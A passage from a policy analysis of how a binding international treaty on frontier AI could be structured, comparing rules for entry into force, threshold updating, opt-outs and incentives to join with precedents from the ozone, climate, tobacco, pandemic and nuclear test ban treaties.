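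Their second argument concerns uncertainty. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma: they know little about a technology while it is new and easy to control, and by the time they understand it, it has become hard to change. A framework convention lets governments wait for better evidence before they write precise rules, and any state may adopt stricter rules at home in the meantime.

But the same features of a framework convention can produce a stalemate. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and that they will still be deadlocked when they negotiate the protocol. Some governments will do only the minimum. The convention may also give the impression that states have regulated AI when they have not, which could draw effort away from better solutions.

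Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. The convention would set precise duties wherever states already agree, including bans on the most dangerous systems, and leave the rest to protocols. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and some form of verification would begin at once. Governments took a similar approach in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, setting detailed rules for shipments and leaving liability to a later protocol.

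The weak point in Villalobos and Maas's argument is how much states already agree on. As evidence of agreement, they cite UN resolutions that endorse "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and growing support for red lines among officials and experts. But a government can vote for that phrase without accepting any particular ban. One of the red lines they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning, which is close to what AI companies are trying to build. A duty to report serious incidents would be easier to start with, since the United States and China have already agreed to alert each other to them.

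### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO members recently tried putting off the hardest question in a treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but left out an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex would govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and who receives the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators set it aside to save the rest of the deal, according to Malay Mail's *Pandemic treaty talks deadlocked, leaving world ‘largely unprepared’, WHO warned* (2026).

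Negotiators meant to finish the annex by May 2026 but did not. Article 12 of the agreement requires access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits to be on an "equal footing", and developed and developing countries disagree about what that requires. Developing countries want companies that use the material to sign enforceable contracts with WHO, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. The contracts would cover reserved supplies in an emergency, licences to manufacture, and payments. Developed countries have resisted compulsory contracts and pressed for rapid access to the material, in some versions without users having to identify themselves.

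At the WHO assembly that month, South Africa's representative said that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". European countries with large drug industries warned that compulsory sharing could stifle research. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reported that the assembly extended the talks for up to a year.

In September, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported no consensus on the issues before them, although delegations told him their positions were converging. He wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the developed countries' position. After another two-week round ended on 13 November, members reaffirmed their aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027, according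 to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

No state has signed the agreement, because it opens for signature only after members adopt the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May that this could be two to three years away.

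Postponing the annex therefore gave WHO members an agreed text but, eighteen months later, no treaty in force. The delay in signing does help protect poorer countries. If the agreement could start without the annex, richer countries might get the cooperation they wanted and never settle the terms for vaccines. Poorer countries could reasonably ask for the same protection in an AI treaty that limited their AI development in return for access to other countries' models.

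AI negotiators would face the same choice over the compute threshold. If states had to agree on a number before signing, that dispute would delay everything else in the treaty, including incident reports. If they could sign first, they could join and then never agree on a limit, much as most parties to the tobacco convention have stayed out of its protocol. The treaty could address this by setting a provisional threshold that applied until the parties agreed on another, so that a government that stalled would leave a limit in force.

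### Tightening the rules without new ratification

Any fixed threshold would soon need revising. The most useful precedent is the "adjustment" in Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which works as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the economics at least once every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
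3. The parties try to reach consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and the proposal passes if it has the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The depositary notifies every party, and the change takes effect six months later unless the parties have chosen another date.

The adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. By contrast, a state can opt out of a change to the International Health Regulations.

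Parties adopted the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these came into force on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). A later set, adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995, came into force on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Each set took about eight months to come into force because the six-month period starts only when the depositary sends out the notice.

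The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, with an exception for essential uses. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018.

The procedure applies only to substances already on the protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the protocol, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They had to do this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

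A compute threshold could work in much the same way. The treaty would put the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in an annex, a scientific panel would review it, and the parties could lower it by a qualified vote. Baker also expects that a treaty would need some means of updating its thresholds. But the Montreal timetable would be too slow. Six months' notice and eight months to take effect make 14 months. On Scher and colleagues' estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so over that period it would fall by a factor of

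3^(14/12) ≈ 3.6

A limit that was right when proposed would be 3.6 times too high when it took effect. Over a four-year review cycle, the factor would be 3⁴, or 81. To deal with this, the parties could agree on a falling schedule in advance, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs, and vote to speed it up or slow it down. They would also be wise to list other measures from the start, such as the computation used to run a model, even if they set no limits on them yet. Otherwise, each new measure would need an amendment and new ratifications.

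The voting rule would be the hardest part to negotiate. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest users great influence. A 1990 amendment (published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat) replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, each would have a veto, because a majority of two states requires both.

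Parties to the Montreal Protocol have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus rather than by vote, which was easier because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. An AI company could not easily replace a model that it was no longer allowed to train. Governments may therefore want the treaty to state how far a vote can lower the threshold, and to require ratification for anything below that.

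### Would a non-binding text be better?

Supporters of non-binding standards can argue that an imperfect text in use is better than a treaty that never takes effect. Governments can apply a non-binding text on the day they endorse it, without going through parliament, and revise it at their next meeting. Companies can sign too, as ten did in Paris in November. Officials may promise more when a mistake will not put their country in breach of international law.

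The Council of Europe's AI convention supports that last point. Wade Hoxtell's GPPi study *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) finds that negotiators reached agreement by making compromises, including exemptions for national security and flexibility over private companies. Hoxtell expects these to weaken the convention, although other compromises made the convention easier for non-European countries to join and easier to adapt to new technology.

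Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for a treaty. From 1989, two UN agencies ran a voluntary scheme through which countries could refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals. Governments made the scheme binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, after years of experience with it. AI safety institutes could similarly try out methods for testing frontier models before they become compulsory.

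But non-binding agreements are not always quick, and they do not always attract more countries. A UN group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The successor body's rules are still voluntary. At a 2026 summit in Spain on military AI, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed a set of non-binding principles, and the United States and China declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. A government that objects to the substance of a rule may refuse it whether or not it is binding.

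The more serious weakness appears when keeping a promise conflicts with a signatory's interests. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a national agreement that covers internal monitoring of models and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government notes that the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and use "will" only for a promise to hold regular meetings. The accord does not change their commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead with development.

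Several international lawyers want governments to start on binding rules now. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings from the heads of AI companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. The German international lawyer Silja Vöneky says the time has come to negotiate treaties. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she argues that states have a human rights duty to reduce massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear. She considers the drafting manageable, since lawyers have already written treaties on outer space and biological safety, but says political will is missing.

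If she is right, changing the form of the agreement will not by itself win over Washington, which rejects centralised international control of AI. But the form could affect how quickly governments act if their position changes. Baker thinks a sudden jump in capabilities or a serious accident could persuade states to accept binding rules, and that they would then want them fast. Lawyers could draft a short treaty in advance, with binding duties to test frontier models and report incidents. The detailed test methods could stay in non-binding standards, which safety institutes would revise as they learned more. A state that let a company skip the tests would be in breach, but governments would not have to ratify a new treaty each time the institutes improved a test.

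## How do ratification rules decide when a treaty takes effect?

Even a treaty that lawyers had drafted in advance would bind no state until enough governments had ratified it. Negotiators decide what counts as enough: they can require a certain number of ratifications, also require that the ratifying states account for a minimum share of the activity the treaty regulates, or list particular states that must join.

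| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Waiting period | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 30 days | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | None if met by 1 Jan 1989; otherwise 90 days | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
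| Tobacco convention | 40 ratifications | 90 days | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | 1 year 9 months |
| Minamata Convention | 50 ratifications | 90 days | Oct 2013 | Aug 2017 | 3 years 10 months |
| Tobacco protocol on illicit trade | 40 ratifications | 90 days | Nov 2012 | Sept 2018 | 5 years 10 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 90 days | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
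| Pandemic Agreement | 60 ratifications | 30 days | May 2025 | Not in force | – |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 44 listed states | 180 days | Sept 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years |

Delays like these would matter more for AI than for mercury. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 70 in the time the Minamata Convention took to take effect.

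### A plain number

If a treaty takes effect after a fixed number of ratifications, willing states can start without the others. The WHO tobacco convention needed forty. According to the United Nations' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a record of every signature and ratification, China ratified the convention in October 2005, eight months after it took effect, and Russia joined in 2008. The United States signed in May 2004 but has never ratified.

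The tobacco protocol also needed 40 ratifications, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, but it took more than three times as long as the convention to take effect. Only parties to the convention could join the protocol, and they first had to be ready to license manufacturers and track cigarette packets. An AI treaty with demanding duties could also be slow to take effect, even if it needed few ratifications.

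Governments can also time their ratifications to reach the required number together. The Minamata Convention needed 50 ratifications and had 44 on 17 May 2017. The next day the EU and seven of its member states joined, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *50th ratification triggers entry of Minamata Convention into force* (2017). The seven states brought the total to 51. The EU's own ratification did not count, because the convention does not count an organisation in addition to its members.

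The Pandemic Agreement has the same rule against double counting, in Article 33 of the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025). It needs 60 ratifications, but none has to come from a country with a large drug industry. The agreement could therefore take effect without most of the governments that could make vaccine companies share their products. Similarly, an AI treaty that required only a set number of ratifications could take effect without any government that has a frontier developer to regulate.

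### A share of the problem

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol made its entry into force depend on consumption as well as the number of ratifications. UNEP's *Article 16* requires 11 ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Eleven small consumers could not have met the consumption requirement, and any country or bloc with more than a third of consumption could have kept the protocol from taking effect by staying out.

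The Kyoto Protocol's second test had a narrower base. It counted only the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of developed countries, and the United States produced about 36 per cent of them. The other developed countries had about 64 per cent between them, so they could still reach 55 per cent when President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. But they could not do it without Russia, which had 17 per cent. The sum without both countries was

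100 − 36 − 17 = 47 per cent

The American refusal had left Russia as the only remaining country with a share large enough to stop the protocol by itself, although Japan, with about 8.5 per cent, came close. Russia used this position to its advantage in May 2004, when the EU settled its terms for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization and President Putin said that his government would speed up its work on Kyoto. Russia handed over its ratification that November, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties in February 2005, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

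The Paris Agreement used the same two thresholds, 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but the percentage was a share of the whole world's emissions. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18 on the figures used for the agreement, so neither could block it alone. If both had refused, the other countries' 62 per cent would still have been enough for it to take effect, but only if nearly all the other large emitters had joined.

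The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement on the same day in September 2016. The European Parliament approved EU membership a month later, which IISD's *A historic day as Paris Climate Agreement crosses a critical threshold* described as the step that would allow the agreement to take effect. Once the EU and several member states had joined, there were 74 parties with 58.82 per cent of emissions, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era*. Political support explains much of the difference from Kyoto, but so does the choice of whose emissions to count. If the negotiators had again counted only developed countries, the United States would have held a much larger share.

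### A list of states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, can take effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. These states were members of the negotiating conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 35 that have ratified. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but any one of the nine could still keep it from taking effect.

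The list is meant to assure each state that it will not have to stop testing first, because a nuclear power gives up more by ending its tests if its rivals can continue. But the list also gives a veto to governments that oppose the treaty. India said during the talks that it could not accept this rule, which it called unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. It refused to join a consensus on the text, so Australia had to take the draft to the UN General Assembly for adoption.

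With a list, one state's refusal can also lead to another's. The US Senate declined to approve the treaty in October 1999. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association notes. Governments have held regular conferences since 1999 to encourage the missing states to ratify, without success.

The treaty has been of some use even before taking effect. States set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, which has built up a worldwide monitoring system. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty can explain only part of this restraint, since the United States had already stopped full-scale testing in 1992. The restraint also does not look secure, because in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests.

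### An example for frontier AI

A treaty on frontier AI could use computing capacity in the way that Kyoto used emissions. The shares below are invented, to show how the arithmetic works:

- **United States:** 55 per cent
- **China:** 20 per cent
- **EU member states together:** 8 per cent
- **Gulf states together:** 6 per cent
- **Japan:** 4 per cent
- **United Kingdom:** 3 per cent
- **All other states:** 4 per cent

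We assume that only the United States and China have frontier developers, that every version of the treaty needs 40 ratifications, and that EU states and Gulf states each act as a group.

| Additional condition | Could it start without both frontier states? | Who could block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Nobody |
| 20% of capacity | Yes | Nobody |
| 30% of capacity | No, at least one must join | Nobody |
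| 55% of capacity | No | The United States |
| 85% of capacity | No | The United States or China |
| The United States and China by name | No | The United States or China |

The 30 per cent rule avoids both problems. Every country except the United States and China has 25 per cent in total, which is too little. If only the United States stays out, the others have 45 per cent, and if only China stays out, they have 80. In general, let *a* be the largest share and *b* the second largest, both written as fractions. A required share *s* makes at least one of the two necessary, without giving either a veto, when

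1 − *a* − *b* < *s* ≤ 1 − *a*

With the invented figures, *s* must be above 25 per cent and no higher than 45. The range is as wide as the second-largest share, so it narrows as one country's lead grows. If the United States had 75 per cent of capacity and China 15, the range would run from just above 10 per cent to 25, and the 30 per cent rule would give the United States a veto.

Under the 30 per cent rule, the treaty could take effect if any one party refused to ratify it, but not if both the United States and China refused. After an American refusal, China could therefore block the treaty alone, as Russia could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol. A 40 per cent rule would be worse because the EU or the Gulf states could then block it too. Without the United States, the total would fall to 37 per cent if the EU also refused and 39 per cent if the Gulf states did.

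China would have little reason to accept limits on training while the United States, with more than half the world's computing capacity, remained free to continue. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal depends on both countries. A treaty like that would be more honest if it named both as required ratifiers, rather than setting a percentage that let it take effect without one of them, even though each would get a veto.

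Unlike limits on training, a duty to report incidents could be useful without the United States or China, because 40 other states could still exchange warnings. Negotiators could therefore let the reporting rules take effect after 40 ratifications, and the training limits only after both countries ratify. A refusal by either country would then delay only the training limits.

A percentage threshold also requires agreed figures. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* lists a table of each developed country's 1990 emissions, which negotiators published alongside the protocol. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a data centre in the Gulf owned by an American company counts as Gulf or American capacity. If all the Gulf capacity in the example counted as American, the US share would rise to 61 per cent, and the highest threshold that other states could meet without the US would fall from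 45 per cent to 39. Governments and companies may also want to keep their capacity secret. A rule that lists the states that must ratify requires no measurements, but the list could soon leave out a state that has newly begun developing frontier AI.

### Approval in the United States

Each government has its own procedure for deciding whether to ratify a treaty. Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president may make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, that requires 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty that most of the Senate supports. If the Senate consents, the president can then ratify the treaty.

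The president can also block a treaty by not sending it to the Senate. The United States signed the tobacco convention in 2004, but no president has submitted it, so senators have never voted on it. The Senate did vote on the test ban treaty and rejected it, with only 48 senators in favor.

Most American international agreements take another route. An executive agreement binds the country under international law just as a treaty does, but it does not need two-thirds of the Senate. Its authority at home can come from:

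- **Congress**, which can pass a law by ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after the talks
- **an earlier treaty** that the Senate approved
- **the president's own constitutional powers**, for example over diplomacy and the armed forces

The United States was the first country to join the Minamata Convention, and did so in this way in November 2013, less than a month after governments adopted it. The Obama administration did not ask for a vote because, it said, existing laws already gave it the powers to carry out the convention. On joining, the United States also declared that changes to the convention's annexes would bind it only if it ratified them, the National Law Review reported.

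The two cases do not show that a treaty's subject determines its route. Under State Department guidance, officials should consider how far an agreement commits the country as a whole, whether it needs new legislation, what Congress prefers and how the government has handled similar agreements. Politics also matters, because senators often object when they think a president is bypassing them, and they can withhold money or refuse to pass laws that the agreement needs.

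For AI, the existing laws would matter most. A president could probably agree to an alert channel with China on his own authority, and his powers over federal agencies might cover testing standards for models the government buys. A ban on large private training runs would be much harder to impose on his own authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not by himself turn a treaty obligation into domestic law when the treaty did not already have that effect, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute before a regulator could stop a company's training run.

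If Congress has to legislate anyway, it could approve the agreement in the same law. In 1972, both houses passed a joint resolution approving President Nixon's interim agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. An AI agreement could follow that precedent, and would then need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Sixty votes are easier to get than 67, but still difficult if the two parties disagree.

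### Approval in China and the EU

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and other important agreements. The State Council, the central government, can approve less important ones. A treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law must go to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee approved the tobacco convention in August 2005, and China deposited its ratification about six weeks later.

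The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress rarely resists the Communist Party's leaders, so their decision matters far more than the committee's vote. The leaders can move quickly, as they did with the Paris Agreement, which the committee approved on the day China joined. They can also wait indefinitely, as with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 and still has not ratified.

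The Council of the EU authorises treaty talks and later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. The European Parliament must consent to most major agreements but cannot rewrite them. If an agreement covers powers that the EU shares with its member states, they often have to ratify it too, each under its own constitution.

National ratification can take much longer than the EU's own procedure. The EU joined the tobacco convention in June 2005, but Italy ratified only in 2008 and the Czech Republic in 2012. An AI treaty that dealt mainly with placing models on the market would fall largely within the EU's existing AI rules, so the EU might be able to join alone, as it did with the Council of Europe's convention. If the treaty included duties on military AI, the member states would need to ratify it too, because they keep control of national defence.

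### Binding every state that does not object

The opt-out procedure of the International Health Regulations is based on Articles 21 and 22 of WHO's constitution, which let its assembly adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the international spread of disease. Before the deadline, a member can reject the regulations or enter reservations to parts of them.

The assembly used this procedure to amend the regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They went through these steps:

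1. WHO formally notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024.
2. Most states then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to object.
3. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, a year after the notice.

The United States announced its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that they threatened national sovereignty. The rejection kept the amendments from binding the United States but could not stop them from taking effect elsewhere. Amendments can also take effect later in some states than in others. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the WHO negotiations, reports that they took effect in Canada on 19 May 2026.

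The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in most of the world less than 16 months after they were adopted, without waiting for a set number of ratifications. The Pandemic Agreement, adopted a year after the amendments, is not yet open for signature. But the faster procedure works because states had already accepted WHO's constitution, which gives its assembly the power to adopt regulations. No international body has such a power over AI, and states would have to ratify an ordinary treaty to grant it.

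Once that treaty existed, an opt-out procedure could keep its technical rules up to date. Article 28 of the Pandemic Agreement allows the parties to use one for technical annexes, giving each party six months to object. The Minamata Convention already works this way, but its example is a warning for AI because major countries can stay outside the updates. Changes to the lists of mercury products and processes that parties must phase out took effect on 25 April 2025. They did not bind China, which gave notice that it did not accept them, or parties that had declared in advance that they would decide for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and B of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2025). The United States made such a declaration.

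The change did not automatically bind either the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. An opt-out rule saves time with governments that are indifferent or have slow parliaments, which may be the main obstacle in most countries. It does little to bind a government that opposes the new rule and is paying attention. If the parties to an AI treaty lowered a compute threshold this way, the United States or China could keep the old one. The Montreal adjustment procedure would prevent that because it has no opt-out, but both governments would have to accept the procedure when they joined.

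### Acting before ratification

States can also agree to apply a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this provisional application for all or part of a treaty if the text provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

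In 2013, Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, before it entered into force for Syria. Syria joined on 14 September under threat of American air strikes, and the convention would not normally have bound it for another 30 days. Syria said it would apply the convention at once, and inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, before the 30 days had passed.

Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of rules for world trade after the Second World War, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. It was meant to be temporary, but governments found it workable and kept adding to it.

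Applying a treaty provisionally creates legal duties that a state can underestimate. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but the text provided for provisional application as far as national law allowed. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, ruling that the treaty's investor protections had applied all along. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for years. A government that remembers the case may refuse a broad clause on provisional application or try to narrow it.

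An AI treaty could apply a few of its articles provisionally, from the day states sign. Under those articles, states might name a contact point, warn each other of serious incidents and pay for a preparatory body like the one that monitors nuclear tests. Officials can usually do these things under existing powers. They could not apply a ban on training from the day of signature unless national law already let them stop a company, so the ban would have to wait for legislation in the countries where the developers work.

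## What makes states join, and how may they leave?

Ratification rules determine how many states a treaty needs, but they give no government a reason to join. A state that stays out avoids the treaty's restrictions and may still get much of the benefit, a problem economists call free-riding. If other countries stopped training dangerous AI models, people everywhere would be safer, including those whose governments had not joined the treaty.

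### A worked example of free-riding

The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models the choice to join as a game between similar states. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. If *n* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 2*n* − 5 and each of the others gets 2*n*.

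| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Suppose a state that joins a treaty alone loses 3, two that join lose 1 each, and three that join gain 1 each. No state then wants to go first. If the treaty takes effect only with three members, each of the three is decisive. When one refuses, the other two will not go ahead without it, so the treaty fails and the state that refused gets 0 instead of 1.

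A fourth state, by contrast, does better outside the treaty, where it gets 6 from the restraint of the other three, than inside, where it gets 8 − 5 = 3. It therefore joins only if it would lose more than 3 in some other way by staying out. The fifth state and all later ones face the same gap, so membership stops at three. The ten states then get 45 between them, when they could have had 150.

Negotiators might require all ten states to ratify, so that any one refusal would block the treaty. But if one state refused, the other nine could still gain 13 each by going ahead without it. They would be tempted to drop the requirement, and the state that refused could count on them doing so.

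In Barrett's model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. Here that is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so three states join. Six would join if the benefit were 1, but only two if it were 4, even though the higher benefit would raise the value of full cooperation from 5 to 35 for each state. The model therefore predicts the smallest membership where cooperation would do the most good. Real treaties usually end up with more parties than they need to take effect, perhaps because they require little or because members have found ways to penalise states that stay out.

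In the model, states are alike and each one's restraint adds the same benefit, which does not fit frontier AI well. Only a few countries can train the most capable models. If the United States and China were the only two, a treaty would depend on both, and Barrett finds that two states can always sustain full cooperation as long as each can see what the other is doing. But if one dangerous model could harm everyone, restraint would achieve little until every capable state had joined, and the last to join could demand a lot in return. Countries without frontier developers would matter too, because companies could move their data centres there to escape the limits.

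### How the Montreal Protocol changed the sums

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay out and cheaper to join. The current text of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports of CFCs to them starting in 1993. Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making these chemicals and may not offer new subsidies for such exports. In the 1987 version, the export ban bound only developing countries that had joined. A non-party can be exempted from the bans if the parties find that it follows the protocol's limits.

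A country that stayed out would therefore lose both suppliers and customers. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the parties never had to impose the bans, because the threat was enough. Other governments believed the threat because the parties had their own reason to carry it out. Without the bans, production could have moved to countries outside the protocol. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. The parties dropped the idea after experts judged it impractical.

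Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. They had to reach the same end point as rich countries, but the delay allowed time for substitutes to become cheaper. From 1991 the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance, also paid them to convert factories and train technicians.

In the example, suppose a trade ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 2 and a fund pays each new member 2. The fourth state then gets 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins. Neither measure would be enough alone. The three existing members can afford the payment because the fourth state's restraint brings them 6 in total.

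Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund by July 2007, according to Barrett. The fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Its published three-year budgets grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026.

Membership rose from about 30 when the protocol took effect in 1989 to 198, the count in allAfrica's *Rwanda*. China and India stayed out at first and asked for financial help. Governments agreed to set up the fund in 1990, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, but both countries also faced the trade bans, so the two effects are hard to separate.

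The protocol had an easier task than an AI treaty would have. Barrett calculates that the benefits of banning CFCs so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The trade bans and the fund had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving there. An AI treaty would have to persuade the leading powers themselves to join.

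Rich countries have also become less generous. Experts estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. Governments that joined an AI treaty for its payments would have reason to ask for a formula that set the amounts in advance.

### Chips, models and shared benefits

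Advanced chips are the closest AI counterpart to the chemicals in the ozone treaty. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies allows only parties to own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. The treaty's agency would normally approve sales of chips between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. It would be stricter about chipmaking equipment. Before approving a sale, even to a party, it would consider whether the buyer might pass the equipment on or leave the treaty. Parties would therefore get chips but might remain unable to make their own, so they would have more to lose by withdrawing.

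This threat works only if the states that control the supply have joined. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Of these four governments, only the Dutch signed either of the 2026 declarations. If the signatories made a treaty, they could try to withhold ASML's machines. But those machines contain American parts, so Washington has some control over their export, and the signatories depend on American chips. If the United States stayed out, it could harm the members more than they could harm it.

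Taiwan is a separate difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China opposes its membership of international bodies. Negotiators could adapt the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that follow its rules. Taiwan could then accept inspections of its factories without joining the treaty, if Beijing tolerated the arrangement.

If the United States and China both joined, access to chips would give nearly every other state a real incentive to join. For China, access would work more as a reward for joining than as a threat against staying out, since Washington already restricts its chip purchases. Offering that reward would be hard for the United States, which would have to relax controls that it moved to tighten in November 2026. American officials could reasonably fear that China would stock up on chips and then leave.

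Members could also offer access to AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a country that leaves, so this benefit can be limited to members. But the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so people outside the treaty could keep using models that are free to download now. Access also carries a risk, because a model that helps a country's hospitals may help its hackers too.

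Many governments have no frontier developer to restrain, so a share in the benefits would matter more to them than the burden of restraint. India is an important case. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India stayed out of the September declaration and has argued that AI governance must not make the capability gap between countries permanent. An offer of computing capacity and a vote on the rules would address that concern better than a threat to cut off chips.

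A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would be harder to design for AI. Experts can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can estimate the value of an AI industry that a country might have built. The parties could still pay for things with a known price, such as data centres for permitted uses, subscriptions to models and the salaries of national inspectors. That would probably satisfy a country with modest ambitions in AI, but it would not satisfy one that expected to become a leading developer.

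### Would trade law allow the limits?

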